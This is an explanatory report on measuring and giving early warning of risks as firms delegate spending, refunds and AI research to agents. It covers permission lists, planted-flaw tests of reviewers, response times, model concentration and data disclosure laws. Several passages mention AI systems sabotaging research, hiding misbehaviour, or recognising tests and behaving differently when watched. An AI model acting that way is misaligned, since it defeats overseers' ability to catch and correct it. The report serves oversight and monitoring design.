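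The first shop has only adopted a new tool. A rising share delegated to agents is a warning sign when agents' powers grow faster than people's ability to notice harm and stop it, when many of the agents depend on one model, or when nobody is left who could do the work themselves. The danger can also grow while the share stays almost the same, for example if an AI company lets an agent decide whether to relax the monitoring of other agents.

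## Which measures could give early warning?

The best early warnings would come from records of what agents may do without approval and from tests of whether people can catch and stop them. Both measures can change before an agent causes harm. However, too few serious failures have occurred to check whether any measure predicts them.

### What a warning has to do

A warning measure has to change before the harm occurs. The shop whose accountant checks refunds weekly could lose $700,000 between checks. If the manager raises the agent's daily limit from $100,000 to $150,000, the possible loss rises to $1.05 million that same day, before the agent has paid any bad refunds. The total of refunds paid would change only later.

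The measure also needs a threshold tied to an action. The shop could decide in advance that the accountant must check daily once the possible loss passes $500,000. Without such a rule, the manager can see the $1.05 million figure and change nothing.

It should also be hard to game. If the rule applied to each agent separately, the manager could split the budget among three agents. Each would stay below $500,000, and the shop could still lose just as much.

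How many false alarms people can tolerate depends on how much it costs to respond to each one. If each real alarm lets the shop prevent a $100,000 loss and investigating an alarm costs $1,000, the shop breaks even with 99 false alarms for every real one. If the shop instead switches the agent off for a week, at a cost of $50,000, it breaks even with only one. A drastic response therefore needs a stricter threshold than a cheap one, such as an extra check.

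### How economists test warning signs

Economists have worked on a similar problem with currency crises, in which a country's money suddenly loses much of its value. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, propose watching several monthly indicators. When one crosses its threshold, it signals that a crisis may follow within 24 months. To find out how good an indicator is, economists compare how often it signals in calm months and in the months before a crisis:

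noise-to-signal ratio = share of calm months with a signal ÷ share of pre-crisis months with a signal

An indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless, and a lower ratio is better. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, calculated the ratios for 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995. The exchange rate's deviation from its trend had a ratio of 0.25. Growth in share prices had a ratio of 1.59, so its signals were more common in calm months than before crises.

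They then tested whether the method would have helped before the 1997 Asian crisis, using a version that combines the indicators into one estimated probability of a crisis. They counted any estimate above 25% as an alarm.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 |

The model missed 75% of the pre-crisis months, and a crisis followed only 37% of its alarms. That was still better than guessing, since a crisis followed 24% of the months without an alarm. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* likewise found that this approach anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses.

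The figures in the table give a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.6. Raising the alarm threshold to 50% would have cut the ratio to about 0.07, because only one of the 338 calm months would have set off an alarm. But only 5 of the 122 pre-crisis months would have set one off, so choosing the threshold with the lowest ratio would have meant missing nearly every crisis.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, avoids this by first deciding how many crises an indicator must catch. BIS's *What do EWIs tell us?* (2018) describes two thresholds for its early warning indicators of banking crises. The amber threshold must catch at least 90% of past crises and the stricter red one at least two thirds, each with as little noise as possible. Even so, only about half of the breaches are followed by a crisis within three years, the period BIS counts. Some of the others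 are too early to count, because an indicator may cross its threshold five or six years before a crisis.

### Too few failures to learn from

Berg and Pattillo had up to 70 crises to work with for each indicator, but the record for AI agents has barely begun. According to Pistillo and colleagues, 2026 brought the first series of real incidents in which AI companies lost control of agents but could still contain the damage. By December, Muse had been available for only three months.

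With so few events, a useless indicator can look excellent by luck. Suppose there have been five serious failures, and an indicator signals at random half the time. It has a 1 in 32 chance of signalling before all five. If researchers try 20 such indicators, there is a 47% chance that at least one will have signalled before every failure. Berg and Pattillo warned of the same danger in their field, where researchers could choose among many possible indicators.

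The BIS pools data from many countries because no single country has had enough crises. Researchers could similarly pool incidents from thousands of firms that use agents. The firms would have to define an incident the same way, and a thousand firms that fail together because of one faulty model would count as only one event. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, note that there are no comparable worldwide data yet on delegated tasks, human overrides or the completeness of agents' logs.

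A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. If a firm restricts its agents after a warning and nothing goes wrong, the method counts the warning as false, although the restriction may have prevented harm. The same problem arises when a government acts on a warning and avoids a currency crisis.

For now, we can judge candidate measures only by reasoning about how they work. They are better suited to showing how vulnerable firms are than to predicting when something will fail.

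### Money that agents may move without approval

The total that agents may spend without approval can give early warning, since limits rise before spending does. Nobody publishes this total. It should be close to zero for Muse and ChatGPT Wallet, since both require approval for each purchase. If Meta or OpenAI introduced monthly allowances, the announcement would be a public warning. The count of payment tools that British authorities tested can show new ways for agents to pay, but it doesn't measure how much they may spend.

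The total amount that agents are allowed to spend would rise whenever more people signed up, even if each agent's limit stayed the same. That rise can still be a useful warning, because one faulty update could then lose more money. A payment company could set its threshold at the amount it could afford to refund, and lower each user's limit when the total got close.

Agents have powers besides spending. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies keep permission lists, which record what their AI systems may do at each level of human approval, including none. They consider this one of the easiest measures to start with, although a company must first decide which actions matter and then keep the list up to date across its teams.

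### Irreversible actions

The number of irreversible actions that agents take without approval would be a useful early warning, especially if it separated minor actions, such as sending a reminder email, from major ones, such as making a large transfer. The percentage of actions that are irreversible would be a worse measure, because it can fall when the number of irreversible actions doesn't. In its February study, Anthropic judged that 0.8% of agents' tool calls were irreversible. If agents made twice as many calls but the same number of irreversible ones, that figure would fall to 0.4%.

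The same study scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. An increase in actions that do could serve as a warning even if the share of irreversible actions stayed at 0.8%. But Claude assigned the scores, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

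By the time irreversible actions become more common, agents have already had the power to take them for a while.

### How often people override agents

A falling override rate might mean people have stopped paying attention. In Anthropic's August figures, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. Resilient Cyber, a computer security newsletter, relayed an earlier figure of 93%. If the two figures are comparable, refusals fell from 7% to 3%.

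But people also override agents less when the agents improve. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An alarm for a one-third drop in interventions would have gone off during what may have been a real improvement.

Software that screens an agent's actions before people see them makes the rate at which users refuse requests even harder to interpret. If the software sends users only the doubtful cases, they may refuse a larger share of requests than before without having become more careful. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. The agent then often finds a safer way to continue, and users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats that use the reviewer.

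### Stopping agents and working without them

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how long monitoring software takes to flag an agent's action, how long a person then takes to review the flag, and how long it takes after the review to fix the problem. In the incident at OpenAI, the last step took two and a half hours, or 89% of the total, so faster monitoring software would have saved little time.

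Anthropic reports that its reviews almost always happen within a week of an agent's work. An agent that acted every ten seconds could take about 60,000 actions in a week. With a delay that long, reviewers can discover a pattern of bad behaviour but will rarely interrupt it. A growing delay could be a sign that reviewers are overloaded. But a company can shorten the delay by letting other agents handle the flags, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those cases separately.

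When a company switches an agent off, people have to do its work, so a test should also measure how much of that work they can handle. With ten trained employees, the company that gets 50,000 refund requests a week could handle just under 10% of them. If it cut that staff to five, it could handle only about 5%, although the agent's share of decisions would stay the same. The company could measure this capacity by switching the agent off for a day without notice. If it announced the drill in advance, managers could bring in extra staff and make the result look better. Companies don't appear to publish the results of such drills.

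### Dependence on a few models

Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. One company with the whole market scores 10,000. Forter's order shares for 23 to 29 November were 53% for Meta, 20% for OpenAI, 19% for xAI, 6% for Instinct and 2% for Google:

53² + 20² + 19² + 6² + 2² = 3,610

That is as concentrated as a market split equally among 2.8 companies. Concentration was higher in the latest week than over the 90 days to 29 November, when the score was about 3,290. American merger guidelines from 2023 call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated, but that threshold is about competition, not how many agents might fail together.

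Forter lists products, but one product may run on several models, and several products may share a model. If Instinct ran on Meta's model, the two would count as a single 59% share, and the score would rise to about 4,250. If Muse instead divided its orders evenly between two unrelated models, the score would fall to about 2,200. A regulator would have to ask the companies which models they use.

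Agents can also depend on the same payment service. Muse, Grok and Instinct all pay through Link and together placed 78% of the agentic orders. If all those orders went through Link, concentration among payment services would be at least 6,084. The tools that agents use are another shared weakness. Stein found that AI helped write 62% of new tool servers by February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. Claude Code was involved in 69% of the AI-assisted servers, so a fault in it could affect agents running on other companies' models.

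The concentration of agents on a few language models can rise long before anything fails, but it doesn't measure how likely a failure is. A shop can't reduce this concentration, but a bank could keep a backup agent on a different model. Some regulators already track how much critical organisations depend on a few models.

### Incidents per million actions

Anthropic's monitor blocked about 20 of every million decisions its internal agents made in August 2026. Cursor's rate of 4%, or 40,000 per million, is 2,000 times as high. This gap doesn't measure how much more dangerous Cursor's agents are, because its reviewer checks only actions that need a judgement, while Anthropic's count covers all of its agents' decisions. Until companies agree on what to count, only changes within one company are informative, and even those may come from a better monitor.

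Severe incidents are rarer, so their rate is harder to estimate. If a company finds none in a million actions, the true rate could still be as high as three per million, at the 95% confidence level. At a billion actions a month, that would be 3,000 severe incidents a month.

Chan and colleagues propose a narrower count of "subversion incidents", in which an AI system tries to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour. For each incident, the company would also record how it found out, how much damage the attempt could have done, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Failed attempts can give warning before one succeeds. But Chan and colleagues caution that the count may be far too low if systems avoid detection.

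### Measures for AI companies

In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed these measures for companies that use agents to develop AI:

| Question | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| Do checks catch problems? | Share of planted flaws that both software and people miss |
| How fast do people respond? | Time from an agent's action to the fix |
| How independently do agents work? | Automation level for each type of task, with a flag where AI leads every task in a line of research |
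| What can agents use? | Computing power they may assign to experiments, and their access to training runs and tests |
| What do people still decide? | A list of decisions that agents may not make |
| Do people judge for themselves? | Share of planted flawed proposals that they reject |
| Do the limits hold? | A description of every reserved decision that an agent made anyway |

The last measure needs no statistical threshold, because a single breach is reason enough to act, but it does need a list of decisions that people must approve. Anthropic is considering a rule of this kind but hasn't said which decisions it would cover.

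Pistillo and colleagues think counts of agents' work will be a poor guide from now on. Once agents write more than 90% of a company's code, for example, that share can hardly rise, even if the agents gain much more authority.

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March. Their central idea is an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Agents can widen the gap by producing more work than people can check, or narrow it by helping to check that work.

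| Where the data come from | Metrics | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; its scores compared with those of people and mixed teams; whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misalignment; computing power needed for a given score | AI systems may recognise a test |
| Staff surveys | Productivity gains; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Researchers may understate AI's part |
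| Work records | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work under different levels of review; subversion incidents | Nobody can count what nobody finds |
| Company data | Number and performance of researchers; uses of computing power; computing's share of spending; permission lists | Some figures also change with budgets and strategy |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. More AI involvement in high-stakes decisions might be harmless if AI's work were improving, but would be worrying if defects were rising too.

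Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, object that such metrics lag behind events and have no threshold at which a company must act. The first objection is too broad, because although defects do appear late, a company changes its permission list before agents use the new permission. The second is fair and applies to Anthropic and OpenAI as well, since neither has proposed thresholds at which its published figures would trigger limits.

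Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit with set consequences for failure. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it and halt any release that depends on it until they could. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything. The audit could detect a loss of understanding before it led to an accident. Still, a researcher who can explain how a program works may not notice a backdoor in it.

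Outsiders can already track one related sign, the number of comments reviewers leave per line of code. Bodkin and colleagues found that this number had fallen in leading open-source AI projects while code output had risen. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, though, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to say.

### Planting flawed proposals

Real failures are rare, but a company can create harmless ones by planting flawed proposals among those an agent makes. If a planted proposal gets through review, someone who knows which ones are planted cancels it before it takes effect. Pistillo and colleagues point to existing tests of this kind. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the testers know.

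The test has to count wrong rejections, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every flaw. Suppose reviewers reject 45 of 50 planted flawed proposals and 10 of 200 sound ones. Their noise-to-signal ratio is the share of sound proposals they reject (5%) divided by the share of flawed ones they reject (90%), or about 0.06. A reviewer who rejects half of each group at random has a ratio of 1. The economists' method works for testing the people who check agents, although nobody can yet apply it to disasters.

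Reviewers who catch all 50 planted flaws could still have a true miss rate of about 6%, because reviewers with that miss rate would catch 50 in a row about one time in 20. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence, they would have to catch about 300 planted flaws without a miss. Reviewing those would take 150 hours at half an hour each. This is feasible for purchase orders or code changes, but a company that releases a few models a year can't hide 300 flawed release decisions among the real ones. It would have to use simulated decisions, which reviewers may treat differently.

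A poor score is more informative than a good one, because reviewers may suspect a test and the planted flaws are only the ones that somebody thought of. If reviewers miss half of the planted flaws when they may be on guard, they probably miss at least half of similar flaws in ordinary work.

Tests of this kind have covered both the software that checks agents at Anthropic and OpenAI and the programmers who approve an agent's commands. But no company has published a test of the safety staff who read the transcripts flagged by this software, and Anthropic has said it did not evaluate this step extensively.

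### When a measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. If a firm requires managers to reject at least 5% of an agent's proposals, some will reject good ones at the end of the month to reach the quota. Berg and Pattillo noted that an early warning system may also stop working after it is published, because people react to it.

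Some measures are harder to game than others. Planted flaws work as long as reviewers don't know which proposals are planted and testers keep inventing new flaws. Audits of understanding are weaker if staff can rehearse their explanations. Precise thresholds also have a drawback. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher who feared that as a red line becomes more concrete, it has less to do with the danger it is meant to mark.

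### Thresholds that come too late

When a quantity grows fast, people have to act well before it reaches the level they fear. If it doubles at a steady rate, the threshold should be

dangerous level ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

where the delay is the time needed to collect the figures, decide and act. Agentic orders on Forter's network doubled about four times in three months. A regulator that needed three months to respond to growth like that would have to start at one sixteenth of the level it wanted to prevent.

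Such an early threshold will cause false alarms, since growth often slows by itself. Using two thresholds, as BIS does, would make those alarms less disruptive. Crossing the lower one could lead to closer checks, and crossing the higher one could lead to limits on what agents may do.

### Calm readings from agents that know they are watched

A low incident rate is reassuring only if agents behave the same way when no one is monitoring them. Chan and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so tests for misalignment may underestimate it.

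Four measures don't depend on how an agent has behaved so far: spending limits, the use of shared models, the time people need to take over, and a person's ability to spot a flaw that another person planted. These measures can't reveal an agent's intentions, but an agent can't make them look better simply by behaving well.

### A ranked short list

1. The powers that agents may use without approval, added up for each underlying model, come first. They change before agents use them, good behaviour can't disguise them, and companies can respond at once by lowering a limit.
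2. The share of planted flaws that get past both software and people comes second. It tests directly whether oversight works and can produce enough cases for statistics, but it covers only the flaws that testers think of.
3. The time needed to stop agents, and the share of their work that people can then take over, ranks third. Unannounced drills can reveal a dangerous dependence early. They rank below planted flaws because a quick stop is useful only after someone has noticed the problem.
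4. Concentration among models and payment services ranks fourth. It indicates how many agents could fail together, but it needs data on the underlying models, and few firms can reduce it by themselves.
5. The number of irreversible actions without approval ranks fifth, because it rises only once agents are already using their powers.
6. Incidents per million actions come last. They appear latest and depend on both the monitor and the agents' behaviour. Companies should still record them in a common format, because without a history of incidents nobody will be able to test the other five.

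The ordinary override rate isn't on the list, because it falls both when agents improve and when people stop checking.

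## Who holds the data, and who could require its release?

Payment companies, AI developers and employers hold most of the records that could show how much people delegate to AI agents, but they choose which figures to publish. Most laws and bills that could make them release more data concern the safety of AI models, so few would reveal how much agents spend or how many decisions they make.

### Who can see what

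| Holder | What it can see | What it publishes | What it keeps private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment firms and card networks | Agents' orders, spending limits and, in some wallets, approvals | Growth rates and an occasional total, such as Stripe's $20 million | Total spending limits, and spending without approval |
| AI developers | Tool calls, permissions, approvals and interruptions | Occasional studies, such as Anthropic's, and account totals, such as Meta's | Regular totals, and what agents may do without approval |
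| Web networks | Requests to their customers' sites | Bots' share of traffic and the growth of agent traffic | The number of requests from agents |
| Employers | Which decisions they have handed over, if they keep track | Very little | Agents' logs and permissions |
| Statistical offices | Firms' survey answers | How many firms use AI, by size and industry | Individual firms' answers |

These records are hard to combine. When a dot buys running shoes through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI knows what the agent was allowed to do and whether the user approved the purchase. The card network knows the amount, and the shop knows whether the shoes were returned. To find out how much money agents spend without approval, someone would have to link OpenAI's records to the card network's.

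Stripe is better placed because users approve spending requests in its Link wallet. It should therefore know the amount and the approval for many orders, and could use that data to break down its $20 million. Yang reports in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Stripe has taken a leading position in how agents pay. If more agents pay through Stripe, one company will hold more of the useful data.

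Figures that firms release voluntarily can mislead even when each one is accurate. Suppose ten payment firms handle equal amounts of agent spending. Spending then triples at five and stays flat at the other five, so the total doubles. If only the first five announce their growth, the public hears that agent spending has tripled.

AI developers have published more about approvals than payment firms have, but Pistillo and colleagues complain that developers publish sporadically and that each uses its own metrics. The reports that accompany new models don't show how much work the company has handed to agents, because each describes a single model at its release. Developers also can't observe agents that customers run on their own computers with downloaded models.

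Merchants often can't tell which customers came through AI. Only 23% can clearly identify both AI-driven traffic and AI-driven purchases, according to PYMNTS's *How 23% of Merchants Captured Retail’s Next Agentic Commerce Advantage* (2026). The other 77% may include merchants who can identify one but not the other. "AI-driven" is also broader than "agentic", so the figure isn't limited to agents.

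Employers should know best which decisions they have delegated to AI, but staff may use it without telling them. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education in mid-2026, while 35% of businesses with at least ten employees reported using it. The figures cover different groups, but the ONS suggests that some employees use AI independently. Larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI.

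### What official surveys ask

The US Census Bureau's regular business survey has no separate question about agents. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the answers from firms with at least 250 employees. About 12% said yes in September 2025, about 30% in February 2026 and about 40% in October. The new wording probably explains much of the rise between September and February, but not the rise after February.

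On 19 October 2026, the Bureau changed the question again because of an executive order. The Bureau now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that this used to be called AI. The examples include "virtual SI agents for customer service", but a firm that uses AI only to forecast sales would also answer yes.

The U.S. Census Bureau asked more detailed questions in a supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. It asked firms whether they used AI in each of 15 business functions, from accounting to purchasing (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, 2025). It also asked whether AI did tasks that employees used to do, and whether the number of such tasks was small, moderate or large. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks chose "small".

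AI can replace a task without being delegated any decision, so a firm whose AI transcribes meetings and a firm whose AI grants refunds could give the same answer. The questionnaire's definition of AI mentions decision-making, but the Bureau doesn't ask which decisions AI may make or whether a person approves them. Only about 10% of businesses responded, though that was still around 117,000 businesses.

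The Bureau plans to repeat the supplement with minor changes, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). It also wants to add three AI questions to the regular survey, on generative AI, total employment and new employees. None of the three would measure agents' authority, but the Bureau is considering other AI topics for later surveys.

The British government has collected some data on delegation to AI. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey of 3,500 businesses from early 2025, found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. The survey also asked AI users how much human oversight they applied to AI's "outputs or decisions". Of these, 84% reported at least some input or checking, including 67% who reported a significant amount, and 2% reported none.

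The oversight question covers both the text an AI writes and the actions an agent takes, so a firm that edits every advertisement its AI writes but lets an agent grant refunds unchecked could honestly report significant oversight. Each firm's answer came from the person responsible for its technology, who may not know how carefully colleagues check the AI's work.

The government repeated the survey between January and April 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) again covers human input and oversight. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that AI use had doubled to 32% of businesses. But the interviews ended more than four months before Muse launched.

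The ONS runs a separate survey that sorts AI into categories such as large language models, image processing and robotics, but has no category for agents. The ONS recently began asking how extensively firms use AI, and 10% of AI-using firms with at least ten employees answered "extensively". A firm could give that answer if everyone there drafted emails with a chatbot and no AI system made any decisions.

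Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, measures how many businesses use various AI technologies. Its surveys up to 2025 had one category for AI that automates workflows or assists in decision-making. Software that settles an insurance claim and software that advises a claims handler would both fall into it.

### What the law could require

California and the EU already require AI developers to disclose some information. Several other routes to disclosure were under discussion in December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) covers an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out plans for an international agreement, the "Manchester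 Compact", in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026).

| Route | Status | What it covers | Would it produce a figure on delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and serious incidents | Not necessarily; companies may include one |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Safety reports on models, which go to the EU's AI Office | Not routinely, but the Commission can request information |
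| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Safety frameworks, evaluations and emergency powers | Only if the new regulator asked for one |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Unlikely |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Possibly, though perhaps not a public one |
| FTC investigation | Under way | Documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy, and executives' testimony | Perhaps by chance |
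| Manchester Compact | Proposed for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents | Not unless countries add one |

SB 53 comes close in one respect, because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A summary could include the share of research that agents lead, but the law doesn't require that figure. Pistillo and colleagues report that California's Government Operations Agency has recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels similar to those Anthropic published voluntarily. Of the ideas discussed here, this recommendation would most directly produce a figure on delegation, although only for AI research.

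The MONITOR Act would help less with measurement because a regulator would examine a model before release, when most customers have not yet given it any powers. The same model might later draft letters for one firm and issue refunds for another. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act could examine permission lists and logs while agents were working. But most of that draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and agents' powers could change a lot in that time.

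The FTC's current investigation is about possible harm to consumers, and companies' answers may remain confidential. The agency can also order companies to file special reports for a general study, and it could use such orders to ask Meta, OpenAI and Stripe the same questions about spending limits and approvals.

Most of these routes apply to companies that develop advanced models. A retailer that lets an agent decide refunds would have nothing to report under them, and neither would most payment firms. Financial regulators and statistical offices are better placed to collect data from these businesses. Central banks, for example, already collect totals for card payments and could ask for separate totals for payments made by agents.

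Outsiders can also learn something about agent use without a new law. Stein used public download records to estimate that about half of agent tool use was in the United States, though downloads can't replace companies' own records.

### Secrecy, privacy, cost and misleading figures

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information secret. A developer that published how much computing power its agents may assign to each experiment could reveal its research plans. Pistillo and colleagues recommend confidential reports to the government, with independent checks. They want a task force at the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to develop a common standard first.

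Confidential reports would let a regulator act on a warning, but the public couldn't judge whether the regulator had responded well. Regulators could publish combined totals if enough companies contributed. If a total covered only Meta and OpenAI, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Adding more companies or publishing broad ranges would make this harder. The case for secrecy is weaker for some payment data. Stripe has already released a dollar total, so publishing the share of it that users approved would probably reveal little more to its rivals.

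Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold individual records than to withhold totals. A payment company can count the orders placed without approval and never disclose who bought what. If the records need closer inspection, an auditor can examine a random sample under strict confidentiality rules. A sample of 2,400 orders would estimate the share of orders that were approved to within about two percentage points, at 95% confidence, even if there were millions of orders.

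A new survey question would add little work for businesses. The Census Bureau could ask, "In the last two weeks, did AI issue a refund, place an order or change a price without a person approving it first?" If 117,000 businesses responded and only the 18% that use AI saw the question, answering it at 30 seconds each would take about 175 hours in total. A large firm could need much longer to find the answer. The Bureau should therefore offer "don't know" as an option and publish how many firms chose it, since it would be useful to learn how many don't know what their agents may do.

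The risk of misleading figures is harder to remove. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared American surveys from late 2025 in which AI adoption was 18% or 78%. The lower figure counts every firm equally, while the higher one gives more weight to firms with more employees. Weighting explains only part of the gap, since the Census Bureau's figure rises only to 32% when its survey is weighted by employment, according to the working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The other 46 points must come from differences such as who answers and what they count as AI. The ONS notes that surveys of senior executives tend to produce higher figures.

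A figure on delegation could vary even more, because people also disagree about what counts as a decision. Withholding the data wouldn't solve this, since companies would still publish figures based on their own definitions. A regulator could instead require separate totals for actions that a person approved, actions that nobody approved and actions with unclear records. If it changed a definition, it could collect figures under both versions for a few months, so that nobody mistook the effect of the change for a sudden rise in delegation.
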